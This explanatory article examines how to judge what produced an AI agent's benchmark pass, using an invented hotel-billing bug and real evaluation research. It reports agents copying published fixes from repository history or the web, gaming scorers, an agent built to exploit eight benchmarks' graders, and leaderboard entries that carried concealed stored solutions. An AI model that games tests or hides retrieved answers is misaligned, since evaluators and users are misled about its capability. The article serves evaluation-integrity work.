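# How to tell what produced an AI agent's benchmark score: model capability, prompt leakage, hidden state, operator intervention or contaminated test data

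## What an agent evaluation measures and records

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, observe the result and act again. In an agent evaluation, the agent receives a task, works on it over many steps and submits its work to a scorer (a program, another model or a person), which grades it. A benchmark is a fixed set of these tasks, and its headline score is usually the percentage that the agent passed. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and product developers use them to decide which model to build on.

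A pass shows only that the agent submitted something the scorer accepted. Both groups read the percentage as a measure of ability, but it is the same whether the model worked out the answers or got them some other way.

### One task from start to score

An invented example introduces the parts of an evaluation. A small open-source library calculates hotel bills. A user reports that a guest who stayed on the night of Saturday 30 March 2024 was charged for no nights. The library divides the time between noon on the day of arrival and noon on the day of departure by 24 hours and rounds down. The clocks went forward that night, so only 23 hours passed and the result was zero. The right fix is to count calendar dates instead of hours.

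A benchmark builder could turn this report into a task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) lists what a real bug-repair task contains. An instruction describes the problem. A container image, which is a packaged copy of a working computer environment, holds the code repository as it stood before the repair. The builder also keeps a reference patch (the repair that the library's maintainers made), a set of hidden tests, and a verifier, which acts as the scorer by running the tests and reading the results. The agent should see only the instruction and the repository.

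The hidden tests come in two groups, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains for SWE-bench, the benchmark that made this format common. Tests in the first group fail on the broken code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after a correct fix, so they fail if a repair breaks something else they cover. For the hotel library, the first group would check the March stay and the second would check ordinary stays in June.

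A run starts when the harness sends the instruction to the model. The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and retries. A model only produces text, so when it writes a request to search the repository for the word "nights", the harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. Next the model may request to open a file, then run a short script, then change a line. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or the time runs out. The scorer then applies the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the repository and runs the hidden tests. If all of them pass, the agent gets one point.

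An agent's score measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses. The harness seems to matter more for some models than for others. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses each on the same 642 tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

Every run also leaves a transcript, the ordered record of its messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent that books flights may end its transcript by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the hotel task, the agent's closing message doesn't affect the score because the scorer checks only the changed code.

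Anthropic often prefers to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took. It found that tests requiring a particular sequence of steps are brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. This is sensible advice for a test designer, but grading only the outcome leaves out the steps, which are needed to explain the score.

Evaluators usually record how an agent reached its result separately from the score. The UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, *Inspect*, is built from datasets, agents, tools and scorers, with further modules for transcript events, logs and approvals. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses four retained items per run: the benchmark's specification, the transcript, the submission and the score record. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until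 someone has read some of the transcripts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) builds AI tools to help people read transcripts, and its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* mentions using these tools to find and fix cases of cheating.

### Five runs that earn the same point

Now let the agent attempt the hotel task five times, under slightly different circumstances, and pass every time.

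In one run the model approaches the task as the benchmark's builder intended, by diagnosing the bug. It finds the function that counts nights, writes a script for the reported stay and gets zero nights. It tries the weekend before and gets one. It prints the number of hours in each stay, sees 23 and 24, rewrites the function to compare dates and runs the script again.

In another, the instruction reveals where the fault is. The writer had the reference patch open and added that the fault lies in the line that divides by 24 hours, so the agent opens that line and changes it. Dan and colleagues found this defect in the original SWE-Bench Pro, where some instructions described the maintainers' repair file by file and others revealed results that the hidden tests check for. Of the 731 tasks, they repaired 18 mainly for this reason and discarded 4 more.

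Even if the instruction is fine, the workspace may contain a solution left by an earlier run. For example, if nobody reset the machine after yesterday's run, a file with that run's repair may still be there, and the agent can open it and copy the change. Anthropic saw something similar in its internal evaluations, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking at the version history from previous trials.

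In the run with a helper, the agent has spent twenty steps on the invoice template, on the assumption that the price is wrong, when an engineer who is watching types that it might want to think about what happened to the clocks that weekend. The agent leaves the template, finds the function and repairs it. It may well have needed no help writing the repair, but it had not found the bug before the hint, and finding the bug was most of the task.

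In the remaining run, the agent obtains the published fix. The library is open source, and its maintainers fixed the bug publicly in April 2024, so the agent may look up the fix or the model may remember it from training. Both happen with real benchmarks. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source code, on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The model therefore needed copying to pass at most about a third of these tasks, and perhaps fewer, since an agent can also fail a second attempt by chance. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for memorization, and found that all three could reproduce the original fix or verbatim details of the problem statement for certain SWE-bench Verified tasks.

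The table lists the evidence an investigator might find afterwards. The published fix has two rows because an agent that looks it up leaves very different evidence from one that remembers it.

| Run | What led to the pass | Trace it would leave | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The model works out that one day had 23 hours | A script that fails, a change to the code, the same script passing | The transcript, step by step |
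| Leaky task text | The instruction names the faulty line | The agent goes straight to that line, with little or no searching | The exact text that the model received, next to the reference patch |
| Leftover file | A repair from an earlier run is still in the workspace | The agent reads a file that is not part of the repository, then makes a near-identical change | A list of the workspace's files before the first step; file reads in the transcript |
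| Human help | An engineer points to the clock change | A message from outside the task and the harness, then a sudden change of direction | The sender of each message; the operator's own notes and approvals |
| Published fix, looked up | The agent finds the maintainers' repair online | A search or download, then a matching change | Tool calls and network logs |
| Published fix, remembered | The repair was in the training data | Possibly none; possibly a detail that nothing in the task supplied | Separate tests of what the model remembers |

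Some of these traces are weak evidence. An agent that goes straight to the right line may have been given an instruction that leaked the answer, or it may just be good. An experienced programmer who sees a missing night at the end of March might suspect the clock change at once. Human help leaves a clear trace only if the engineer typed into the logged conversation. If she edited a file by hand, the transcript may show only that the file changed between two steps.

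A trace can cast doubt on a score even when nothing in it looks like misconduct. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which the bug description hinted that an older fault had returned. The agent found the old repair in the repository's history and followed it almost line for line, and its patch passed. A human developer given the same assignment would have done the same, but it is a problem here because of what the test is meant to measure. Shao and colleagues make the same point about reading files, which is ordinary in software repair but becomes a problem when one of the files contains the solution. They also distinguish between whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether it counted towards the score.

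### Provenance, and why accuracy cannot supply it

The five runs differ in provenance. In the art trade, a painting's provenance is the account of where it came from and whose hands it passed through. Buyers ask for it because a good forgery can look just like the original. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web's main standards body, W3C, applies the idea to data. It defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. For the hotel task, the entities include the instruction, the files in the workspace and the final patch. The activities are the model's steps and the test run. The people are whoever wrote the task and the engineer who made the remark about the clocks.

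Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, use the term "success provenance" for the question of whether an agent's pass depended on an answer that it acquired during the evaluation. They object that ordinary accuracy gives one point for a correct answer however the agent got it. In the hotel task, all five runs might end in identical patches, and a scorer that receives only the patch must give them all the same score.

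Better tests would not help with this. Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Many real tasks miss that standard, but even on a task that met it, all five runs could still earn the point, because the standard concerns the solution and not how the agent arrived at it.

More tasks would not help either. Two agents could each pass 60 out of 100 tasks, one by diagnosing all 60 bugs and the other by diagnosing 40 and copying 20 repairs that it could not have produced. If a company then gave both agents 100 tasks of similar difficulty from private code, with no published answers, it should expect about 60 repairs from the first agent and 40 from the second.

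Luo and Peng deliberately produced this kind of distortion on a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. When two models of different sizes had only the information that the benchmark allowed, the larger one led by 5.0 percentage points. When Luo and Peng made the correct answer available to both, the larger one scored 0.6 points lower, a difference too small to show that the order had reversed. Someone who saw only the second pair of scores would conclude that the two models were about equally good.

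### What a run's record can never contain

An investigator therefore needs the run's record to tell the runs apart. The record may help with most rows of the table, because the deciding event happened during the run or the immediate preparation for it, and someone could have recorded it. But training ended before the harness sent its first message, so a record of the run can't show what the model was trained on.

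*DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can diagnose faults in software spread over several machines, used transcripts to detect retrieved fixes but needed a separate experiment to test what GPT-5.4 already knew about the bugs. Early transcripts showed agents searching the repository's history for the later fix and retrieving it. After the researchers removed the later history and disguised the workspace names, the number of GPT-5.4 attempts that an automatic check flagged fell from 102 out of 360 to 4, and the transcripts showed that retrieval had largely stopped. In the separate experiment, the model had to answer without the repository, its history, any tools or the internet. It did worse than with the repository in every version of that test, which suggests that memory alone does not account for its results.

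Other researchers face the same limit. Dan and colleagues cut their agents off from the internet, which they say prevents retrieval at test time but not memorisation during training. Luo and Peng do not try to infer a model's training history, and they note that results from even their cleanest condition reflect whatever the model already knew. Shao and colleagues ruled three hand-labelled runs out of scope for their audit because the model had recalled the answer without using a tool.

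Occasionally a transcript does contain a hint. While working on a task from Django, a widely used web framework, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning an option that the hidden tests required but the task description did not explicitly ask for, and it guessed roughly which version had introduced the option. OpenAI took this as a sign of contamination. But such a hint appears only if the model writes the thought down, and it could have come from general knowledge of Django as easily as from the benchmark's own solution. To get firmer evidence, OpenAI had another model question the three models directly, over as many as 15 turns per task.

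The limit matters most when the record looks clean. Suppose the hotel run's record is complete and contains no leaky instruction, stray file, message from an engineer or download. The investigator can then cross off four rows of the table, which leaves diagnosis and memory. The record may not show which of the two occurred, because a model that remembers the April 2024 repair can open the right file, run a script and change the line in much the same order as a model that has never seen the repair.

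## What counts as the model's own capability

Whether a model should get credit for remembering the April 2024 repair depends on what the score is meant to measure. A company that maintains popular open-source libraries might not care whether the model remembered the repair or worked it out, since it gets its fix either way. The difference should matter to a company that wants help with private code, because no model can remember a repair that nobody has published.

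Whether "the model did it" therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The phrase means that the model reached the result by using that ability, the intended capability, and from authorised information, which is what the benchmark's rules allow the agent to know or look up during the task. In the hotel task, the authorised information is the instruction, the repository and whatever the model knows about programming and calendars. The intended capability is finding and repairing a fault that is new to the agent.

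Psychologists have long had the same problem with traits such as personality, which nobody can check directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) borrows their term, construct validity, for whether a benchmark measures what its builders intend. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Freiesleben and Zezulka apply validity to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. They argue that a score supports a substantial conclusion only together with stated assumptions. They ask researchers to state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against them, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Their examples are prediction benchmarks, not agents. Using a score on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, to support a claim about new photographs of the same kind needs only fairly light assumptions, while a claim about image classification in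 general needs further assumptions about how ImageNet relates to other image problems.

Very broad claims also need a theory. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a benchmark score alone can't justify crediting a model with "reasoning". Researchers would first have to specify how reasoning relates to other capabilities, then check whether the scores fit. The claim that a model can repair bugs is more modest, but it still needs an argument connecting it to the score.

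### From a score to a capability

The argument has three premises:

1. The agent completed the task.
2. An agent that keeps to the benchmark's rules needs the capability in order to complete the task.
3. No source outside those rules supplied the success in this run.

If all three hold, the pass is evidence that the agent has the capability. (Crediting the model takes one more step, because the harness contributes too.)

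The first premise fails when the scorer accepts work that doesn't complete the task. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) use "outcome validity" to mean that a scorer's result truly indicates success. They cite earlier findings that the tests in SWE-bench Verified accepted some incorrect patches, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

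The second premise fails when the task is easier than it looks. Zhu and colleagues call a task valid when an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the target capability. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent serves airline customers, some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. An agent that returns empty responses changes nothing, so it passes these tasks without knowing any ticketing rules. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Other tasks are invalid because agents that have the capability still fail them. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, limits on how often an agent could contact the sites stopped agents from finishing.

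The leaky instruction, the leftover file, the engineer's hint and the published fix all make the third premise false. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, sort the cases they found at CAISI similarly. In "solution contamination", the model obtains information that improperly reveals the solution, which makes the third premise false. In "grader gaming", it exploits a gap in the automated scoring, which makes the first false. They define cheating by the damage it does to the measurement, which occurs when the model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it.

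A claim can still be true even if a premise used to support it fails. The agent that copied yesterday's repair might have diagnosed the bug on a clean machine, but its pass isn't evidence that it could have.

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley showed that the first premise can fail completely. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team built an agent to exploit weaknesses in the evaluation software of eight influential agent benchmarks. The agent solved no tasks, but it scored 100% on six of the benchmarks (roughly 100% on one of these), about 98% on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer.

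A faulty scorer can thus also explain a pass, as can leakage, hidden state, human help and contamination. The Berkeley agent was built to find such faults, so its scores show how exploitable the benchmarks are, not how often ordinary agents pass by exploiting them. The rates were much lower in CAISI's own logs, where Hamin and Edelman attribute a successful solution to grader gaming in at least 0.2% of logs on SWE-bench Verified and at least 4.8% on an internal cybersecurity benchmark.

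### Exposure, use and credit

Shao and colleagues call these conditions "protocol validity". A score supports a claim about a capability only if success under the evaluation protocol requires that capability. The protocol consists of the environment, the information that reaches the agent, the scoring rule and the means of verification. They separate the last two because a scoring rule only assigns credit, whereas verification provides evidence that the agent earned it in a way that fits the claim. They count every available action that can raise the score as part of the effective task, whether or not the designer thought of it.

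The HackDetect audit method is based on a three-step account of how protocol validity fails. The protocol exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the benchmark credits the resulting score to the intended capability. HackDetect looks for evidence of each step separately, and the hotel task shows why that is necessary.

A repair left in the workspace from yesterday's run inflates the score only if it contributes to a patch that passes. If the agent never opens the file, its pass counts as much as one on a clean machine, though the evaluator should still clean the machine before the next run. If the agent opens the file only after finishing its own repair and changes nothing afterwards, the file can't have contributed to the patch, even though the transcript looks bad. If the agent copies the file at once but yesterday's repair is wrong, the patch fails the hidden tests and the score isn't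 inflated.

A score can also be misleading when the agent has exploited nothing. For example, the agent may give up and submit the repository unchanged, and a bug in the scorer may record a pass. Shao and colleagues found that WildClawBench, a benchmark of long real-world tasks, gave full marks to an empty submission. An evaluator who searches transcripts only for suspicious behaviour would miss this kind of error.

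Breaking a rule does not necessarily make a score misleading. Shao and colleagues record a violation if an agent edits a file outside the area it may change, but they call the score misleading only if it is inflated and undoing the edit would lower it. An agent can also follow every rule and still produce a worthless measurement.

They also grade how the agent engaged with a shortcut. Engagement is passive if the agent received the information without looking for it and the information influenced the result, as with the leaky hotel instruction. It is active if the agent deliberately sought the shortcut, and engineered if the agent built a mechanism around it. The grade describes the agent's behaviour and does not measure how much the shortcut distorted the score. An instruction that gives away the whole answer can distort a score as much as an elaborate scheme can.

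### Recalled theorems and permitted searches

The definition is easy to apply to a leftover file but harder to apply to memory, because all of a model's knowledge comes from training, and it shouldn't lose points just for having that knowledge. Suppose a mathematics benchmark includes a question about the shortest distance from a point to a line. The model shows mathematical ability if it works out the answer using Pythagoras's theorem, which it learned in training, but not if it only repeats a memorized answer to that question, such as 12.

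Recalling the theorem will help the model with the next problem, but recalling the answer 12 will not. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that evaluators use a score on a sample of tasks to estimate performance on tasks the model has not seen, and that the simplest justification for doing so assumes the test data are independent of the model. A model that knows theorems can meet that assumption, but one that trained on the test answers violates it. They add that some dependence is tolerable, though it may make the estimate much less precise.

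A case from AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks, falls between the two. The task involved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. It pointed to a publicly documented network of 60 comparisons. The agent wrote out the published construction and received full marks, though its transcript contained no independent search for one. Shao and colleagues count this score as misleading. That seems right if the benchmark claims to measure discovery, because the agent recalled the whole answer. The result would still satisfy an engineer who only needed a good sorting network.

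Finding a solution online raises the same difficulty. Zhu and colleagues note that some benchmarks are meant to test whether an agent can search for, retrieve and combine information. An agent that finds the fact on a web page during such a benchmark has done what the task asked, unless the page lists the benchmark's own questions and answers.

On other benchmarks, a passing run may not show the model's own capability even when searching is permitted. Shao and colleagues examined runs on Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of scientific research tasks, and found that in most passing runs the agent found the solution in the paper the task was based on and copied it. These runs fail the second half of the definition, because the benchmark was intended to test independent derivation and analysis. They may still satisfy the first half, since scientists look up papers too and the agents may have used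 nothing that was off limits.

An evaluator can respond by blocking the source or by changing the claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka's last step would narrow the conclusion from "can do scientific research" to "can find and reproduce published solutions", which is itself a useful ability. Hamin and Edelman would prefer evaluators to agree beforehand on what agents may use in each benchmark, partly because scores are otherwise hard to compare.

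### Memory that the harness supplies

Memory supplied by the harness is the hardest case, because it can change a score greatly without giving the agent any outside information about the task. The best example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline.

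OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the official harness for much of the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning retained and with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

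In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter harness uses context management designed by the model's developer, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter, both on the semi-private games. It also breaks the scores down by reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

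| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 points at low effort. Effort hardly changed the scores with the adapter, although those scores were too close to 100% to show much difference.

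According to ARC Prize, the standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. It now publishes both results with labels, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

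OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% score and describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated. A footnote says that OpenAI's harness changes two settings to better match real-world use, and that the changes do not target ARC-AGI-3. The post's results table puts the 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% comes from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

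Neither score looks like the result of contamination. The adapter adds no facts about the games and only preserves what the model has seen and thought. The dispute is over whether the test is meant to measure how well a model manages its own memory. If it is, the adapter does some of the work that should be left to the model. OpenAI can reasonably reply that the people who set the human baseline could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

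The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness hand-crafted for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A person seems to have built their understanding of the game into the harness, and that understanding did not transfer. Retained reasoning and compaction, by contrast, are general features, and they helped Astra on games for which nobody had tailored them.

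### The model or the whole system

Some researchers would stop trying to separate the model from its harness, since every score depends on both. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers routinely present as progress in models. *SciWorkBench* (2026), which tests agents on scientific work, ran four models in two harnesses and found that neither harness was consistently better. It concludes that a model's score means little unless the harness is specified.

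Measuring the system as well as the model makes practical sense because customers use the model inside a product. OpenAI recommends evaluations that use the settings of its own products. A test that removes a feature every customer has will underestimate the performance customers get.

Measuring the model separately helps a developer who already has a harness and wants to know which model to put in it. She can't learn this from scores that four companies got with their own harnesses. ARC Prize also has a scientific reason: it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a task-specific system. It therefore keeps results from domain-specific harnesses off its official leaderboard and lists them on a separate, unverified one, as described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark.

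Other evidence suggests that the model usually matters more than the harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated the average effect of each model and each harness across many benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. But these averages can hide large harness effects, because a harness that helps one model and hurts another may have an average effect near zero.

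*MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the harness, how well the two suit each other, and chance differences between repeated runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tests whether changing the harness moves a score more than rerunning the same harness does. It found no harness that led consistently, though one beat a rival by 14 points over two runs when paired with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so a poor score may reflect how carefully someone connected the harness.

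The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that chain-of-thought, the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, began as software that outside researchers built around GPT-3. OpenAI later developed the idea internally and sold it as part of a model, o1. The paper predicts that the best general ideas from today's harnesses will also be built into models. If retained reasoning is one of them, it will count as part of "the model alone".

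Readers can interpret a score without settling this dispute if they know the conditions that produced it. Others can check a reported score of 99.9% for "Astra with retained reasoning and compaction" or 62.7% for "Astra with the standard harness". If the report says only "Astra scores 99.9%", readers may compare that figure with scores from other conditions, as happened with the 7.8%.

In judging what produced a pass, it matters more whether the harness contains knowledge about the particular task. If the harness lets the agent on the hotel task remember its first twenty steps, the model still has to diagnose the problem itself. If the harness's standing instructions also include a reminder to check for clock changes whenever a date calculation looks wrong, the agent has most of the diagnosis before it opens a file.

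## Prompt leakage

Prompt leakage occurs when the text given to an agent contains or implies the answer the agent is supposed to work out. A standing reminder about clock changes is one example.

People also use "prompt leakage" for two other things. One is the publication of a benchmark's prompts, as when someone posts the hotel instruction on a forum. This can help an agent only if its model is trained on the post or the agent finds it, so it belongs with contamination. The other is when a user gets a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the instructions its developer placed before the conversation. That is a security problem for the developer and doesn't explain how an agent passed a test.

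### Where an answer can enter

The instruction is only part of what the model reads. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes how a harness builds the prompt from the task description, the system prompt, the list of tools and the run so far. Any of these can contain the answer, as can files and messages added to the conversation later. The table gives invented examples for the hotel task.

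| Source of the text | How it could give away the bug |
|---|---|
| Task description | "The fault lies in the line that divides by 24 hours." |
| Worked example | A sample repair fixes the same fault in a car-hire library |
| Tool description | The help text for the test tool reads "runs the clock-change tests" |
| Instruction file that the harness loads | A note tells the agent to count dates and never hours |
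| File name | A directory listing includes "test_clocks_forward" |
| Error message | After a failed attempt, the harness returns "clocks-forward stay: expected 1, got 0" |

Prompt leakage has occurred in real evaluations. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, found SWE-bench Verified tasks whose bug report described the maintainers' fix verbatim, including which files to change. They also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents across benchmarks. Its team found a data leak in a τ-bench agent that worked from examples in its prompt.

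File names and error messages can leak answers, and they are easy to overlook because nobody writes them as part of the instruction. Programmers give tests descriptive names to help colleagues, and showing the expected output in an error message is good practice in ordinary software. But if the answer is a single number and the harness allows retries, an agent that submits 13 and reads "expected 12" can then submit 12 without solving the task.

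### Answers in harness files

The best-documented cases of answers in harness files come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line. The agent from one entrant, ForgeCode, starts by writing itself an instruction file, AGENTS.md. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, the agent repeatedly downloaded a task's solution from the internet and put it in that file. The maintainers rescored those trials to zero. Once the solution was in the file, it had the same effect as an answer leaked through any other instruction. A reviewer who skipped the set-up steps might have thought the agent had solved the task itself.

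OpenBlock's agent OB-1 came with answers already in its software. Monk Z (2026), who develops a rival agent and used it to examine recent leaderboard entries, describes the discovery in *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*. OB-1's published package contained 48 recordings of successful runs, each for a different task. For those tasks, the harness added a note to the system prompt telling the agent to read the recording at the start. The last recording dated from 6 March 2026. OB-1's entry reached the leaderboard the next day and was in first place on 13 March. Monk Z also reports that the package concealed this behavior.

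A competitor has an interest in this story, but the Terminal-Bench maintainers confirm its main point, that OB-1 carried stored solutions. They removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

The recordings covered just over half of the benchmark's tasks. Each one showed OB-1 passing the task, so the agent may have been able to solve some of these tasks unaided, though perhaps not every time. A recording could then turn an occasional pass into a reliable one. In at least one recording, however, the agent had help, because it mentions that it already has a reference solution.

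In a third case, QuantFlow's agent Pilot uploaded each task's test folder during set-up. The company said this was accidental and left over from its own testing code. The maintainers removed the entry but invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

Terminal-Bench counts giving the agent task-specific information as cheating. This rule clearly covers a recorded solution, but it less clearly covers general advice. OB-1's package also held eight guides to particular kinds of task. Monk Z argues that such guides would be defensible if the developer disclosed them, and praises the one on Core War, a game in which small programs compete inside a simulated computer, as a well-written reference. That guide teaches the game, though it includes working programs. Another guide comes close to doing the task for the agent, because the task asks for one input that gets past a web filter and the guide recommends a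 specific input.

### Specification, hint and answer

The same distinction applies to the wording of a task. The hotel instruction could take three forms:

- A specification: "The library charged a guest for no nights after a stay on the night of 30 March 2024. It should charge for one night, and bills for other stays should not change."
- A hint: the same text, followed by "Think about what happened to the clocks that weekend."
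- An answer: the same text, followed by "In the function that counts nights, subtract the calendar dates instead of dividing the hours by 24."

The specification describes what a correct repair must achieve, but the agent still has to find the cause. The hint reveals most of the diagnosis. Given the answer, the agent only has to find the function and make the change.

A useful test is to ask who could have written the text. The user who reported the wrong bill could have written the specification without knowing anything about the code, but only someone who knew or suspected the cause would have added the other sentences. NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, uses a related test for contamination, which asks whether the information goes beyond both what the evaluators intended and what would be available in the setting that the task imitates.

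Real users sometimes diagnose a bug and propose a fix when they report it, so a bug report that contains the whole fix is realistic even if the benchmark's builders wanted to test diagnosis. Mohl and colleagues call such reports "arguably allowable" but say they make the tasks essentially trivial.

A benchmark that tests only whether agents can write correct date calculations could include the hint in its specification, because it does not measure whether they can find the fault.

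### Grading leaks from 0 to 3

Mohl and colleagues wrote a rubric for grading "ground truth access" in a transcript. This category is broader than prompt leakage because it also includes solutions in files, on the web or apparently in the model's memory.

| Score | Level | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence | The agent does not appear able to reach the answer, and any attempts fail |
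| 1 | Potential | The agent can reach unintended material, but it is unclear whether the material helps |
| 2 | Clear | The agent can reach disallowed material, such as solution code, but this is not enough to pass |
| 3 | Impactful | The agent demonstrably obtains the answer and passes as a result |

Five people graded transcripts with the rubric. The team also built scanners, which are language models instructed to read a transcript and grade it on the same scale. It developed the ground-truth scanner on SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench, MLE-Bench, MLRC-Bench and Terminal-Bench 2.0. It then tested that scanner on other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench, and on three new benchmarks, KernelBench, Tau2 and CVE-Bench. The test covered 1,081 transcripts, and people checked 333 of them. The scanners missed some problems and raised many false alarms, so the team recommends that people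 verify whatever the scanners flag.

The clearest leaks were in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. One task told the agent to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 read the labels in the plotting script and never ran the scripts. The human grade was 3. In SWE-bench Verified, besides the revealing bug reports, the team found agents that copied the later fix from the repository's history.

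Other cases were harder to grade. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack known security flaws in web applications, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that it seemed to remember from training. The human grader gave this a 1 because it was unclear whether this was a violation or fair use of public knowledge. On Tau2, a successor to τ-bench, one scanner gave a customer-service conversation a 3 because it contained an order number. The human grader gave it a 0 because exchanging such details is part of the task.

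As with the OB-1 recordings, even a grade of 3 doesn't prove that the agent needed the answer, so a pass with that grade needs a rerun. The grade also depends on whether the agent passes, so two agents that read the same leaked text can get different grades for the same flaw in the task if only one of them passes.

### Writing questions that do not contain the answer

A benchmark builder can prevent some leaks while writing the questions. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes controls for a test in which agents use the records of a simulated company to answer questions. For example, an agent may have to determine whether an employee could have known about a meeting on a given date.

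A language model words each question without receiving the correct answer. It gets only surface details such as the person, the date, the type of event and a style of phrasing. GroundEval rejects any question that contains the answer, a document's identifier or loaded phrases that suggest what should have happened. For example, "Why did nobody write the required report?" would reveal that no report exists. If the model's wording repeatedly fails these checks, GroundEval uses a fixed neutral template instead.

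An agent could also exploit patterns across questions. If the answer to nearly every question about one employee were "no", the agent could learn to say no whenever her name appeared. GroundEval limits the number of questions about each person and each type of event, balances the kinds of answer and shuffles the order.

Flynt measured how much the wording still revealed about the answers by comparing DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores on the 96 questions without records or tools to its scores with both.

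| Type of question | Question only | With records and tools |
|---|---|---|
| What a person could have known | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| Cause and effect | 0.220 | 0.063 |
| Whether something is absent | 0.487 | 0.359 |

Flynt attributes the question-only scores on the first two types largely to regularities in the phrasing, and treats a small gap between the columns as a warning that the wording may be enough to answer. The warning is sensible, but the model may also have used the records badly, since it did worse with them on two of the three types. Comparing the scores with guessing is more informative. Flynt describes the 0.487 as close to chance, which suggests that the wording of those questions reveals little about the answers.

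### Keeping the prompt and removing the suspect text

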